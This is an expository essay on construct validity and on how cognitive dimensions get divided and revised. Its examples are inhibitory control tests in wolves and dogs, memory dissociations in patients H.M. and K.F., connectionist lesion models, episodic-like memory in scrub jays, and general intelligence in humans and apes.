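# Construct validity and the revision of cognitive dimensions in animals, people and AI systems

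## Constructs, dimensions and the evidence that tests them

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Working memory, anxiety and self-control are constructs, which researchers infer from how people or animals perform. Researchers usually divide a broad capability such as intelligence into several constructs, and a proposed list of them is a decomposition. Each entry on the list is a dimension, on which a person, an animal or an AI system receives a score. Proposing a decomposition is much easier than finding out whether the scores assigned to each dimension measure the same attribute and whether different dimensions measure different attributes.

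### Two tests of self-control

Animal researchers have two common tests for whether an animal can hold back an impulse. In the fence test, food lies just behind a wire fence, and the animal has to turn away from the food and walk round the fence to get it. In the cylinder test, food lies in a transparent tube, and the animal has to reach in at an open end instead of bumping into the wall. Both tests seem to measure a kind of self-control called inhibitory control, the ability to block an impulsive response in favour of a better one, but they may not measure the same thing.

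Marshall-Pescini, Virányi and Range (2015), in *The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control*, gave the cylinder and fence tests to wolves and dogs that the Wolf Science Center in Austria had raised in the same way. The wolves did better at the fence, averaging 22 seconds on the first trial and 10 on the last, compared with 34 and 33 for the dogs. The dogs did better on the cylinder, with 95% of trials correct compared with 77% for the wolves. An animal's cylinder score did not predict how long it lingered at the fence, with rank correlations of only 0.12 in 14 wolves and 0.15 in 11 dogs. Both correlations are positive, but they should be negative if the tests measure inhibitory control, because an animal with good control should score high on the cylinder and linger less at the fence.

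The data are too thin to conclude that there are two abilities here. With 14 wolves, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.12 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate relation in the expected direction remains possible. In the cylinder test, 9 of the 13 dogs scored 10 out of 10, which leaves little variation between dogs from which to measure a correlation.

Later work hasn't settled the matter either. In *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks*, Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) gave 67 dogs a battery of the usual tests and found that their results did not correlate across tasks. But *Impact of Training Discipline and Experience on Inhibitory Control and Cognitive Performance* reports that dogs that passed the A-not-B test were also more likely to pass a detour test. (In A-not-B, an animal finds food several times in one hiding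 place and must then look for it in another.) *Dogs and wolves do not differ in their inhibitory control abilities* reports no difference between the species on a battery of non-social tests.

### A network of laws

Psychologists usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, such as teachers' judgments for an early intelligence test. This works as long as everyone accepts the criterion, but no such criterion exists for anxiety or inhibitory control. A committee of the American Psychological Association worked on the problem between 1950 and 1954 and added construct validity to its list of kinds of validity. Cronbach and Meehl, who both took part, then explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

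For Cronbach and Meehl, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect the construct to things one can observe, and others connect it to other constructs. They call the whole system a nomological network. In their invented example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using X only to predict sweating needs no further justification, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Further study finds that X correlates .45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because a measure of ambition should correlate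 with social class and vocational aims.

Results can also change the construct itself. In another of their examples, an investigator starts with seven tests that seem to measure intelligence, including vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, reaction time and judging the midpoint of a line. Only four correlate, all of them verbal, so the investigator redefines intelligence as the manipulation of words. Then a block-design test with mimed instructions also correlates with those four, and the investigator has to change the definition again.

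When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory around the construct, or the experiment, according to Cronbach and Meehl. The failed prediction alone does not show which. All three are possible in the comparison of wolves and dogs. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues raise the possibility that the cylinder test partly measures attention to the human who puts the food in, since dogs look at people more than wolves do, and that the fence test partly measures understanding of space. Or both tests may be fine and "inhibitory control" may be a name for several abilities, in which case the theory would need to separate them. The experiment may also have been too small.

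When correlations are disappointing, a researcher may split the construct. Cronbach and Meehl consider this legitimate only if the split is tested on new data, because almost any set of disappointing correlations will suggest some division after the fact, and the sample that suggested it cannot also confirm it. Few researchers have carried out the whole programme that Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers widely use the term construct validity but seldom quantify it, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

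### Several traits, several methods

The idea of a network is useful but loose, and Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of it into a table that researchers can fill in. They observe that every test combines a trait with a method. An anxiety questionnaire, for example, measures anxiety but also whatever else affects how people fill in questionnaires. Separating the trait from the method requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

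Suppose researchers score a few hundred dogs on inhibition and memory, measuring each trait with both an apparatus task and a questionnaire for the owner. The numbers here are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, i.e. how well a measure correlates with a repeat of itself.

| | Inhibition, task | Memory, task | Inhibition, owner | Memory, owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition, task | (.80) | | | |
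| Memory, task | .25 | (.80) | | |
| Inhibition, owner | .55 | .10 | (.85) | |
| Memory, owner | .12 | .50 | .30 | (.85) |

Measurements by the two methods correlate for inhibition (.55) and for memory (.50), which is evidence of convergent validity. Inhibition measured by one method hardly correlates with memory measured by the other (.10 and .12), so the table also shows discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different constructs are only weakly related. Different traits measured by the same method correlate somewhat more (.25 and .30), and the excess is a method effect. For example, owners who think highly of their dog may rate it well on everything.

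Suppose instead that the two methods correlate at only .15 for inhibition and .12 for memory, while the correlation between inhibition and memory rises to .60 within the tasks and .70 within the owner questionnaires. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would see a strong correlation of .70 and might conclude that dogs have a general intelligence. The full table does not support that conclusion, because most of what the questionnaire scores share is specific to the questionnaires.

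Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a table. Correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods should be clearly above zero. These correlations should also be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method, and preferably higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. With three or more traits, the pattern of relations among the traits should be similar across methods.

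Real tables did badly. In one that Campbell and Fiske reprint, peers rated 166 people on intelligence and effort, which were also measured objectively. Rated intelligence correlated .46 with objective intelligence, but it correlated just as highly with objective effort. In another table, rats' hunger and thirst correlated .87 in an activity wheel. Retest correlations in the wheel were .83 for hunger and .92 for thirst, so it could barely distinguish the two drives. Between the wheel and an obstruction box, the correlation was .48 for hunger and only .33 for thirst.

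Research on human self-control provides a modern example of the same pattern. *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life* found that most of five questionnaire scales of self-control correlated strongly with one another, with correlations as large as .78 in absolute value. Laboratory tasks that are supposed to measure the same thing hardly correlated with the scales; for three of the five, no correlation with a task reached .09. A meta-analysis of 282 samples by Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern, summarised in *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity*, found correlations between −.02 and .18 between such tasks and self-reports. The questionnaires may agree with one another because they are questionnaires, which would be a method effect, or the questionnaires and tasks may measure two constructs that share a name. Correlations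 between measures of a single trait can't distinguish these explanations, so the table has to include a second trait.

When a table shows no convergence, Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait "is not a functional unity". Discrimination is also limited, because a researcher can show that inhibition differs from memory and attention, but never that it differs from everything else. Still, the matrix remains in use, and Marsh et al. have recently extended it by using correlations between estimated latent variables rather than between raw scores.

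### One factor, and what unreliable scores hide

Behind most claims that several tests measure one thing stands a simple model. It treats each score as the sum of a common part and a private part:

score = loading × factor + error

The factor is a statistical variable that the analyst infers from the correlations among the scores. A test's loading measures how strongly its score depends on the factor. The error covers everything else that affects the score, and the model assumes that the errors of different tests are uncorrelated.

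Put all scores and the factor on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between two tests is then the average product of their scores. Multiplying out (loading₁ × factor + error₁) × (loading₂ × factor + error₂) gives four terms. The three that contain an error average to zero, and the factor squared averages to 1, so what remains is

correlation = loading₁ × loading₂

Four tests with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 should therefore have correlations of .56, .48, .40, .42, .35 and .30. The model can fail because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. For example, the correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4 (.56 × .30 = .48 × .35 = .168). If tests 3 and 4 correlate at .55 instead of .30, they share something that the other tests lack and one factor is not enough, which is the usual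 statistical reason for splitting a dimension.

Noise complicates all this. A reliability of .50 means that half the variance of a score is random, and random variance weakens every correlation the score enters into. The standard correction divides it out:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Two tests that correlate .30 and have reliabilities of .50 each have a corrected correlation of .60. The same formula raises the rats' correlation between hunger and thirst from .87 to 1.00, and the correlation between the two measures of hunger (reliabilities .58 and .83) from .48 to .69. So the wheel does not separate the drives at all, and the two measures of hunger agree better than they seemed to. But the correction removes only random noise. If some rats like running in wheels, they will do so again on the retest, and the reliability estimate will include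 this as true variance. A corrected correlation of 1.00 on a single apparatus may therefore be entirely a method effect.

In animal research, the reliability of tasks is often unknown. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, argue that researchers should establish a task's reliability before they discuss its validity, and that claims about the diverse structure of inhibitory control may be premature. The evidence they review is mixed. Performance on the cylinder task was repeatable in Australian magpies from the juvenile stage to adulthood, but not in North Island robins over a year. Human tasks have similar problems. In *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations*, error rates on two standard inhibition tasks correlated much more strongly between people than from moment to moment within a person, and the poor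 reliability of the momentary scores explains at least part of the difference.

Even when the scores are reliable and one factor fits them perfectly, that factor may not be an ability that produces the scores. For example, four tests could draw on six independent mental processes, with each process serving a different pair of tests and each test using its three processes equally. Any two tests would then share one of their three processes and correlate at .33. A one-factor model with loadings of .58 would reproduce all six correlations exactly, even though no process serves more than two tests.

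Shared method produces the same illusion by another route. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each in a verbal and a pictorial form. By one estimate a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the items for about 21%, and the subject matter for only about 11%. The general factor might be experience in workshops. It might also come from the multiple-choice format of all four tests, or from differences in how hard people tried. Until someone adds more different methods and more different traits, they say, the general factor "remains uninterpretable". Cronbach and Meehl took a similar line: a researcher may use factors as a convenient frame of reference, but whoever calls them real dimensions takes on a substantial burden of proof. (What a construct has to be in order to count as real is a question of its own, on which psychologists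 and philosophers disagree.)

### The same test in different populations

Comparing wolves with dogs, or children with chimpanzees, also assumes measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to its construct in the same way in each population. In the one-factor model, two individuals with the same amount of the construct should have the same expected score, whichever population they come from.

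In an experiment that Loyant and colleagues review, New Caledonian crows that had learned to track rewards in a human's moving hand were more likely to pass the A-not-B test than crows that had trained on an unrelated choice task. A crow may therefore fail the test because it doesn't follow hands, regardless of how well it can inhibit a response. Apes forage with their hands, so a researcher who compared them with untrained crows would mistake the apes' familiarity with hands for greater inhibition.

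Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal used to hands scores 4 + 2 × inhibition on a test, and an animal not used to them scores 2 + 2 × inhibition. Two animals with equal inhibition then differ by 2 points, so we can't use the group averages to compare inhibition until we correct for that difference. The multiplier may differ as well. If the second group scores 4 + 0.5 × inhibition, inhibition has little effect on its scores, and a correlation found in the first group will shrink in the second. The test may still rank individuals correctly within each group, so it can be good for comparing crows with each other even if it is useless for comparing them with apes.

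### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers learn about a decomposition from correlations among test scores, and also from evolution, growth, and what happens when they interfere with the system.

Comparative evidence concerns whether performances vary together across individuals, species or AI models. A decomposition is doubtful if two reliable tests of one dimension don't correlate, or if tests of two supposedly separate dimensions correlate as highly as their reliabilities allow. The main difficulty is choosing the level at which to compare. Loyant and colleagues report that the cylinder and A-not-B tests correlated strongly across 36 species, while a reanalysis of individual animals from the same project found no correlation between them. Both results can be right, because species' average scores may rise together due to another difference between species, such as the use of hands, even if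 the two performances are unrelated within each species.

Measurement noise could also explain the missing correlation among individuals. Critics point out in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* that the 36-species project gave each animal ten trials with the cylinder but only one trial of A-not-B. A single pass or fail is a very noisy measure of an individual. Averaging over a species removes much of that noise, so the two tests could correlate among species but not among individuals even if they share a construct. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence that they measure different constructs.

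Phylogenetic evidence about which capacities belong together comes from shared ancestry and the order of evolutionary changes. If one part of a supposedly single capacity appeared, improved or vanished in a lineage while another part stayed the same, the capacity looks like several separate ones. Wolves and dogs share a common ancestor. If domestication improved performance on the cylinder task and worsened it on the fence task, a single dimension of inhibitory control could hardly explain both changes. But comparing only these two species cannot show which lineage changed, and cannot easily show why, because wolves and dogs differ both in domestication and in how much they cooperate with their own kind. To separate those two influences, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues suggest testing a related species that was never domesticated and also depends less on cooperation, and they mention that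 coyotes and jackals hunt in groups less than grey wolves do.

Testing more species does not necessarily provide more evidence, though. Ten monkey species and ten parrot species may have inherited their performance from two ancestors, in which case the sample of twenty provides close to one independent comparison. Similar performance in distantly related species can also mislead. Ravens and great apes do about equally well on the cylinder task, but they have very different brains and a remote common ancestor, and may succeed by different means.

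Developmental evidence is the order in which performances appear, separate or merge during growth, or during training in the case of AI. Tests of one dimension should change roughly in step. If children master one test long before another, and progress on the first does not predict progress on the second, that is evidence against assigning both to one dimension. But tests also differ in what they require besides the ability of interest. Infants of 6 to 11 months have great difficulty not reaching straight at a toy behind a transparent barrier, and some of that may come from inexperience with transparent things. In pheasants, at least, experience with transparent surfaces improves performance. An age gap between two tests may therefore reflect the barrier rather than a second ability. Tests of different dimensions can also improve together, because nearly everything improves with age. Vocabulary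 and running speed, for example, will correlate in a sample of mixed ages.

Intervention evidence shows what changes, and what doesn't, when someone alters a component, a representation or a training history. It is the strongest form of mechanistic evidence, which concerns the internal parts and processes that produce a performance. In marmosets, damage to the prefrontal cortex impaired reaching around a barrier. Cronbach and Meehl describe an early human case in which patients did worse on the Porteus maze after brain surgery but no worse on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued from this that the maze was the better measure of planning. In an AI model, researchers can remove or replace the activity of chosen parts of the network (ablation), or push its internal activations in a chosen direction (steering). If an intervention impairs performance on one test of a dimension but not on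 another, that is evidence against the dimension. An intervention that always changes two dimensions together is evidence against treating them as separate.

Damage may impair one test and spare another only because the first is harder, so one selective loss is weak evidence that the two tests measure different abilities. Researchers therefore look for a second intervention that impairs the second test and spares the first, and they call the combined pattern a double dissociation. Loyant and colleagues add that every task draws on several abilities and that a single brain region is unlikely to control any one of them. The marmosets' failure at the barrier shows that the task depends on the prefrontal cortex, but it doesn't show whether the animals lost inhibition, attention, or their grasp of where the open side was.

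## How memory was divided into systems

For a long time, psychologists could treat memory as a single faculty that some people had more of than others. Much of the evidence against this view came from a few patients with brain damage who had lost one kind of memory and kept another.

### What H.M. lost and kept

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from H.M., a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. The removal ran 8 cm back from the tips of the lobes and probably included the front two-thirds of the hippocampus on each side. H.M.'s seizures became less incapacitating, but he no longer recognised the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom.

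*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes him 19 months after the operation. He gave the date as March 1953 and did not remember the man he had been talking to just before he entered the examining room. At home he reread the same magazines without finding them familiar, and half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten. He scored 67 on a standard memory scale, where the average is 100, but his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, and many tests found nothing wrong with his perception or reasoning.

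His early memories seemed intact. He and the two other worst-affected patients in the paper could also remember a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted them, but they forgot it as soon as their attention shifted.

The paper compares ten patients to help identify which part of the removal mattered. All eight whose operations had damaged the hippocampus on both sides had some memory loss. A woman who had lost only the tissue in front of the hippocampus scored 125 on the memory scale, and a woman who had lost the hippocampus on one side scored 90, close to her IQ of 93. The amount of tissue removed only roughly predicted the severity of the loss. One patient with a 5.5 cm removal was about as badly off as H.M., while another with a 6 cm removal had a moderate loss. Scoville had never removed the hippocampus without its neighbours, so the combined damage may have made the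 loss so severe.

Milner later found that H.M. could still learn a skill. In a study she published in 1962, he traced the outline of a star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. His errors fell over three days of practice, and he kept the improvement from one day to the next, although he did not remember having done the task before. Psychologists later used results like this to distinguish memory for events and facts from the learning of skills.

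### K.F. and the opposite pattern

In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory by passing through a short-term store. This model could easily explain H.M., because an injury might destroy the later stage and spare the earlier one, but it could not explain a patient with a ruined short-term store and normal learning. According to Davies in *Double Dissociation*, when Elizabeth Warrington suggested to Tim Shallice that she had found such a patient, he told her this was "theoretically impossible".

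Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, tested K.F., a 28-year-old patient who had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. They read him digits at one per second and asked him to repeat them. He was always right when he heard only one digit, but he correctly repeated only 12 of 20 pairs, 6 of 20 triples and 1 of 20 strings of four.

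Poor hearing or poor speech might produce the same scores, so Warrington and Shallice tested for both. They read K.F. lists of numbers and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He tapped for all 20 targets and made one false tap in 60, so he could hear and identify numbers at the speed they were read. They also let him answer by pointing at printed numbers instead of speaking, and he did hardly any better. His trouble grew with the number of items he had to remember.

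His long-term memory was fine. He learned a list of ten words in 7 attempts, compared with an average of 9 for healthy people, and two months later he still knew seven of them. He and H.M. had both taken the same two kinds of test:

| | H.M. | K.F. |
|---|---|---|
| Digits repeated in order | six | one or two |
| Learning pairs of words | zero on the hard pairs, no gain with practice | 14.5 points (healthy average 15.7) |

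K.F.'s results also cast doubt on the idea of a single short-term store. When he read the digits instead of hearing them, he got 19 of 20 pairs right. Warrington and Shallice suggest that people may have a separate short-term store for what they see. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called the studies of K.F. the "most devastating evidence" against the idea that people use the short-term store as a workspace for thinking. If they did, K.F. should have been helpless at reasoning and learning, because he had almost no such store, but he wasn't. Baddeley and Hitch went on to describe working memory as a system of several parts, only one of which stores spoken words.

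### From two patients to two systems

H.M. and K.F. together form a double dissociation. The argument from such a pair to separate systems needs several premises, the first three of which Davies sets out as working assumptions of the field:

1. The mind has components that work somewhat independently, so an injury can damage one and spare another.
2. Injury only subtracts. The spared components go on working as before, and the brain does not grow new ones.
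3. All healthy people have the same components, so the two patients started out with the same system.
4. H.M. can repeat digits and cannot learn word pairs, while K.F. can learn word pairs and cannot repeat digits.
5. A difference in how hard the two tasks are cannot explain both patients.

The conclusion is only that learning word pairs and repeating digits each require something the other does not. The two tasks may still share most of their components. Premise 2 is also somewhat doubtful in K.F.'s case, because he was injured at about 17 and had eleven years in which to find other ways of learning. Davies points out that a patient who finds a new use for old components does not violate the premise, but such a patient's good score may then be weak evidence of how healthy people do the task.

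Premise 5 needs care, because two patients can each be better at a different task even when a single system does both tasks. In an invented example, performance on the first task stays at 90% until half the system is gone and then collapses, while performance on the second falls steadily with the damage. A patient with 40% damage might score 90 on the first task and 60 on the second, and a patient with 80% damage might score 10 and 20. This case can be recognized because the first patient scores higher than the second on both tasks. Shallice therefore required each patient to do better than the other on one of the tasks. H.M. and K.F. meet this condition.

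Dunn and Kirsner (1988) required even stronger evidence. If a single quantity drives performance on two tasks, and more of it never hurts, then plotting patients' scores on one task against their scores on the other must give points on a curve that never turns down. H.M. and K.F. cannot both lie on such a curve. But a single quantity could still produce their pattern if more of it improved one task and worsened the other. To rule this out too, Dunn and Kirsner wanted scores on the two tasks to rise together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. This extra requirement seems unnecessary for digit span and word pairs, since it is hard to see why losing some general memory resource would make anyone better at either.

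The single-process argument is stronger against the other division that amnesic patients inspired. People identify a blurred word faster if they have seen it recently, an effect called priming. Amnesic patients often show nearly normal priming for words they cannot recognise as having seen before, so many psychologists concluded that priming belongs to a separate memory system. Shanks and Berry (2012) defended a model in which a single memory strength underlies both priming and recognition. Each score is that strength plus noise, with much more noise for priming.

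Suppose recognition and priming depend on a single memory strength, and amnesia halves it. If this lowers recognition by half a standard deviation, and priming is five times as noisy, it lowers priming by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 25 times as many people, and studies of amnesia are usually small. So priming could look intact even though the strength behind it has been halved. The same problem affects any claim that a patient is "normal" on a noisy test. A patient described in 1995, M.S., showed the reverse pattern of normal recognition and no visual priming, which a single strength cannot explain by itself. But M.S. had lost part of his visual cortex, and a fault in how he processed the blurred words might explain the pattern without a second memory system.

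### Networks with the same symptoms

A more general challenge came from simulated brain damage. Of two patients with reading disorders, CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. These figures cross over as Shallice required, so by the usual argument the brain has separate components for abstract and concrete words.

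Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that reproduced this pattern and had no such components. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes how it worked. The network learned 40 words. It turned the letters of a word into a pattern of semantic features, and that pattern into sounds. A concrete word had more features than an abstract one. A further set of "clean-up" units received the semantic pattern and fed back into it, pulling a slightly wrong pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Words with many features benefited most from this, while words with few features depended more on the connections coming from the letters. Cutting connections from the letters therefore hurt mainly abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units hurt mainly concrete words. (Researchers now do similar things to language models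 when they ablate parts of them.)

Damage to one set of connections in a network can produce both halves of a double dissociation. This addresses a possible objection to the earlier result, that the network did have two components, though not the ones a psychologist would have guessed. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer, where letters connect directly to meanings and meanings connect to one another. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of the 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among meanings hurt only concrete words.

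Neuropsychologists write up striking patients rather than a random sample. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, use their own neural network to argue that apparent double dissociations may be the two tails of a bell curve. If enough patients have much the same injury, a few will happen to be unusually bad at one task and a few at the other, and those patients end up in journals.

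Bullinaria is less impressed, because a single unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as a module, and removing a few units produces dissociations in any direction. When he and Nick Chater made their networks larger, the apparent double dissociations became single ones. He accepts that Plaut's result is real, but thinks the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged places "modules", a word he would rather drop. The one exception he found is that frequent irregular words and rare regular words can dissociate both ways in a network without modules, because frequency and regularity each protect a word from damage. A researcher who did not account for frequency would mistake this for evidence of two systems.

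Davies defends neuropsychologists against this criticism, arguing that hardly any of them ever claimed a double dissociation proves separate systems. In Davies's view, they infer the best explanation, as other scientists do, and a network that produces the same symptoms is a rival explanation to weigh in each case. Chater, one of the critics, reaches a similar conclusion, that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for finding the structure of the mind, although even a single dissociation can be a problem for a particular model.

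The rival explanations look weak for H.M. and K.F. Malharin and colleagues' simulated patients were impaired on both abstract and concrete words, but more on one kind than the other, whereas K.F. learned words about as well as healthy people did and H.M. had an ordinary digit span. K.F. is also unlikely to be a chance extreme, since Warrington and Shallice cite two patients of the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria who had damage in a similar region and similar trouble repeating what they heard. The case for separate systems for abstract and concrete words is much weaker, because a difference in the number of features is enough to explain the results.

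### What, where and when

In 1972 the Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving divided long-term memory further, into semantic memory, which holds facts, and episodic memory, which holds events a person has lived through, along with their place and time. He later defined episodic memory by the experience of reliving an event. Someone may know that she visited Paris at four because her parents told her, but by this definition she has an episodic memory of the trip only if she can relive it.

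People use words to report reliving an event, so this definition makes it very hard to look for episodic memory in animals. Clayton and Dickinson (1998) went back to testing the content of memory. They worked with scrub jays, birds that hide food and return for it later. The jays hid worms in one place and peanuts in another, in two sessions 120 hours apart. They could search 4 hours after the second session, so on some trials the worms were 4 hours old and the peanuts 124, and on others the reverse. Jays prefer worms to peanuts, but worms rot. One group of birds had learned that worms were inedible after 124 hours. For another group, the experimenters had always replaced the old worms with fresh ones.

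On the test trials the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand, so that smell could not guide the birds. Jays that knew worms rot searched for worms when the worms would still have been fresh, and for peanuts when the worms would have been rotten. The other group searched for worms in both cases. The first group must have used some information about what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

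Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory because nothing in the birds' behaviour could show whether they relived hiding the food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* defines the term by the three kinds of content, and by that definition cuttlefish seem to have it too. The ancestors of cuttlefish and jays diverged more than 550 million years ago, so the ability may have evolved twice.

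Suddendorf and Busby argued in 2003 that the new criterion, memory for what happened, where and when, is neither necessary nor sufficient for episodic memory. People know what happened at their own birth, and where and when, without remembering it, and they vividly relive events that they cannot date. Barton and Barrett raise a related objection in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), as part of a broader criticism of using human categories in animal research. They regard "episodic-like" as a cautious, agnostic term that researchers adopted because behaviour consistent with one interpretation does not rule out others. For instance, a jay might respond to how much a memory has faded without knowing when it hid the worm.

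The objection seems right, but limited in scope. The jays' success is evidence about memory for what, where and when, which is a good construct that researchers can test in many species. To connect it with Tulving's construct, they would need to show that the two are correlated where both can be measured. They could test whether people who cannot relive events also fail a hiding task like the jays'.

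### Amnesia and imagination

Evidence for separating memory for events from memory for facts came from people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three such people, injured between birth and the age of nine. All three had severe amnesia for daily life and could not reliably say what they had done that day, but they had attended ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were low-average to average. These cases are difficult to reconcile with the idea that people learn facts only through remembered episodes. However, the dissociation is one-way, and facts have an advantage over events because a child can hear the same fact many times but experiences each event only once.

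Ten years later, another result suggested that episodic memory might have been defined too narrowly. Hassabis and colleagues (2007) asked five patients with hippocampal amnesia to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay, which does not require remembering any particular event. Four of the five gave much poorer descriptions than healthy people did, and the scenes they imagined tended to be fragmented rather than spatially coherent. If the hippocampus is needed to construct scenes, then the loss of memory for past events may be one consequence of a wider loss, and a dimension of "scene construction" would include parts of both memory and imagination, which had been treated as separate.

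Other patients complicate this. Squire and colleagues (2010) found that people with hippocampal damage could imagine future events in normal detail, and suggested that earlier patients who failed might have had damage elsewhere too. Jon, one of the three patients with early injuries, can also imagine scenes well despite his poor memory for events. He may be drawing on general knowledge, such as what beaches look like, or using what is left of his hippocampus. Donna Rose Addis nevertheless went further than Hassabis and colleagues, arguing in 2018 that remembering and imagining are the same constructive process working on different material. Jon's case is hard to reconcile with that view, but a double dissociation would also require someone who remembers events normally and cannot imagine scenes.

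## General intelligence in people, apes and other animals

H.M. and K.F. each lost one ability and kept others, which suggests that the mind has separable parts. But healthy people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) analysed ten tests that 1,091 Scots had taken at about age 70. The tests included copying patterns with blocks, recalling a story and repeating digits backwards. All 45 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from .16 to .62, with an average of .39.

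Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Charles Spearman described it in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, now known as g. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in people's scores, and that most researchers have accepted that g exists since John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets. Researchers agree much less about what causes it.

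### Three explanations of the same correlations

Spearman's explanation was a common cause, a kind of mental energy that contributes to every test and that people have in different amounts. Later versions replace the energy with something more biological, such as how efficiently the brain processes information.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed that the correlations don't require a common cause. In their model, called mutualism, a child starts with independent abilities that help one another to grow. A good vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for example, and good reasoning helps a child work out what a new word means. In a much simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the other's final level:

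vocabulary = vocabulary limit + 0.2 × reasoning

reasoning = reasoning limit + 0.2 × vocabulary

A child whose limits for vocabulary and reasoning are both 100 ends up at 125 on both abilities. If the vocabulary limit is 130 instead, the child reaches about 156 on vocabulary and 131 on reasoning, even though the reasoning limit is still 100. When the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across children, the final abilities correlate at .38.

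Kovacs and Conway (2016) explain the correlations by overlapping processes, as in the earlier example of four tests and six processes. In their theory, a vocabulary test and a spatial test each need specialised processes, but both also use a shared pool of executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Because many tests draw on this pool, they all correlate, even if no single process is common to all of them. The executive processes are also a bottleneck, because someone with an excellent spatial sense will still fail a spatial puzzle if they lose track of what they were doing. On this view, g is a summary of the scores, like a price index, and causes nothing. The theory fits the close relation between g and working memory (Burkart and colleagues put the average correlation at .72), but a common cause that also affects working memory would fit it too.

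All three explanations can produce the same correlations in a single group of adults, so those correlations can't show which one is right. Studying children as they grow might help, because mutualism implies that the correlations are weak in young children and become stronger. But Ritchie and colleagues describe the evidence for changes in the structure of g over the lifespan as inconclusive. Interventions are more promising. If there is a common cause, raising it should improve scores on every test, while improving a single skill should not affect the others. Under mutualism, a gain in one ability should spread to others.

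### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Researchers can also study the question in animals by looking for g in species without language or schools. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) designed the Primate Cognition Test Battery to find out whether social intelligence could have evolved separately from other cognitive abilities. Its 16 tasks were planned as two domains, physical and social. The physical tasks include tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a tool, and the social tasks include following a person's gaze and understanding pointing. The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and better than both ape species on the social tasks.

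This suggests that species can differ in one domain and not the other, but Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparative psychometrics* that differences that appear on only some tasks could have causes other than cognition. One possible cause is that the tester is human, so chimpanzees in a gaze-following task, unlike children, have to follow the gaze of another species.

If social cognition is a single ability, an individual chimpanzee that does well on one social task should tend to do well on the others. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed the chimpanzees' and children's scores with this in mind. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst says in advance which tasks belong together and then tests whether the correlations agree. The planned division into social and physical did not fit. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) then gave 13 of the tasks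 to another 99 chimpanzees and found yet another structure:

| Sample | Groups of tasks that emerged |
|---|---|
| 105 children, reanalysis | spatial; other physical; social |
| 106 chimpanzees, reanalysis | spatial; a mixture of other physical and social |
| 99 chimpanzees, Hopkins | spatial; tools and causes; social |

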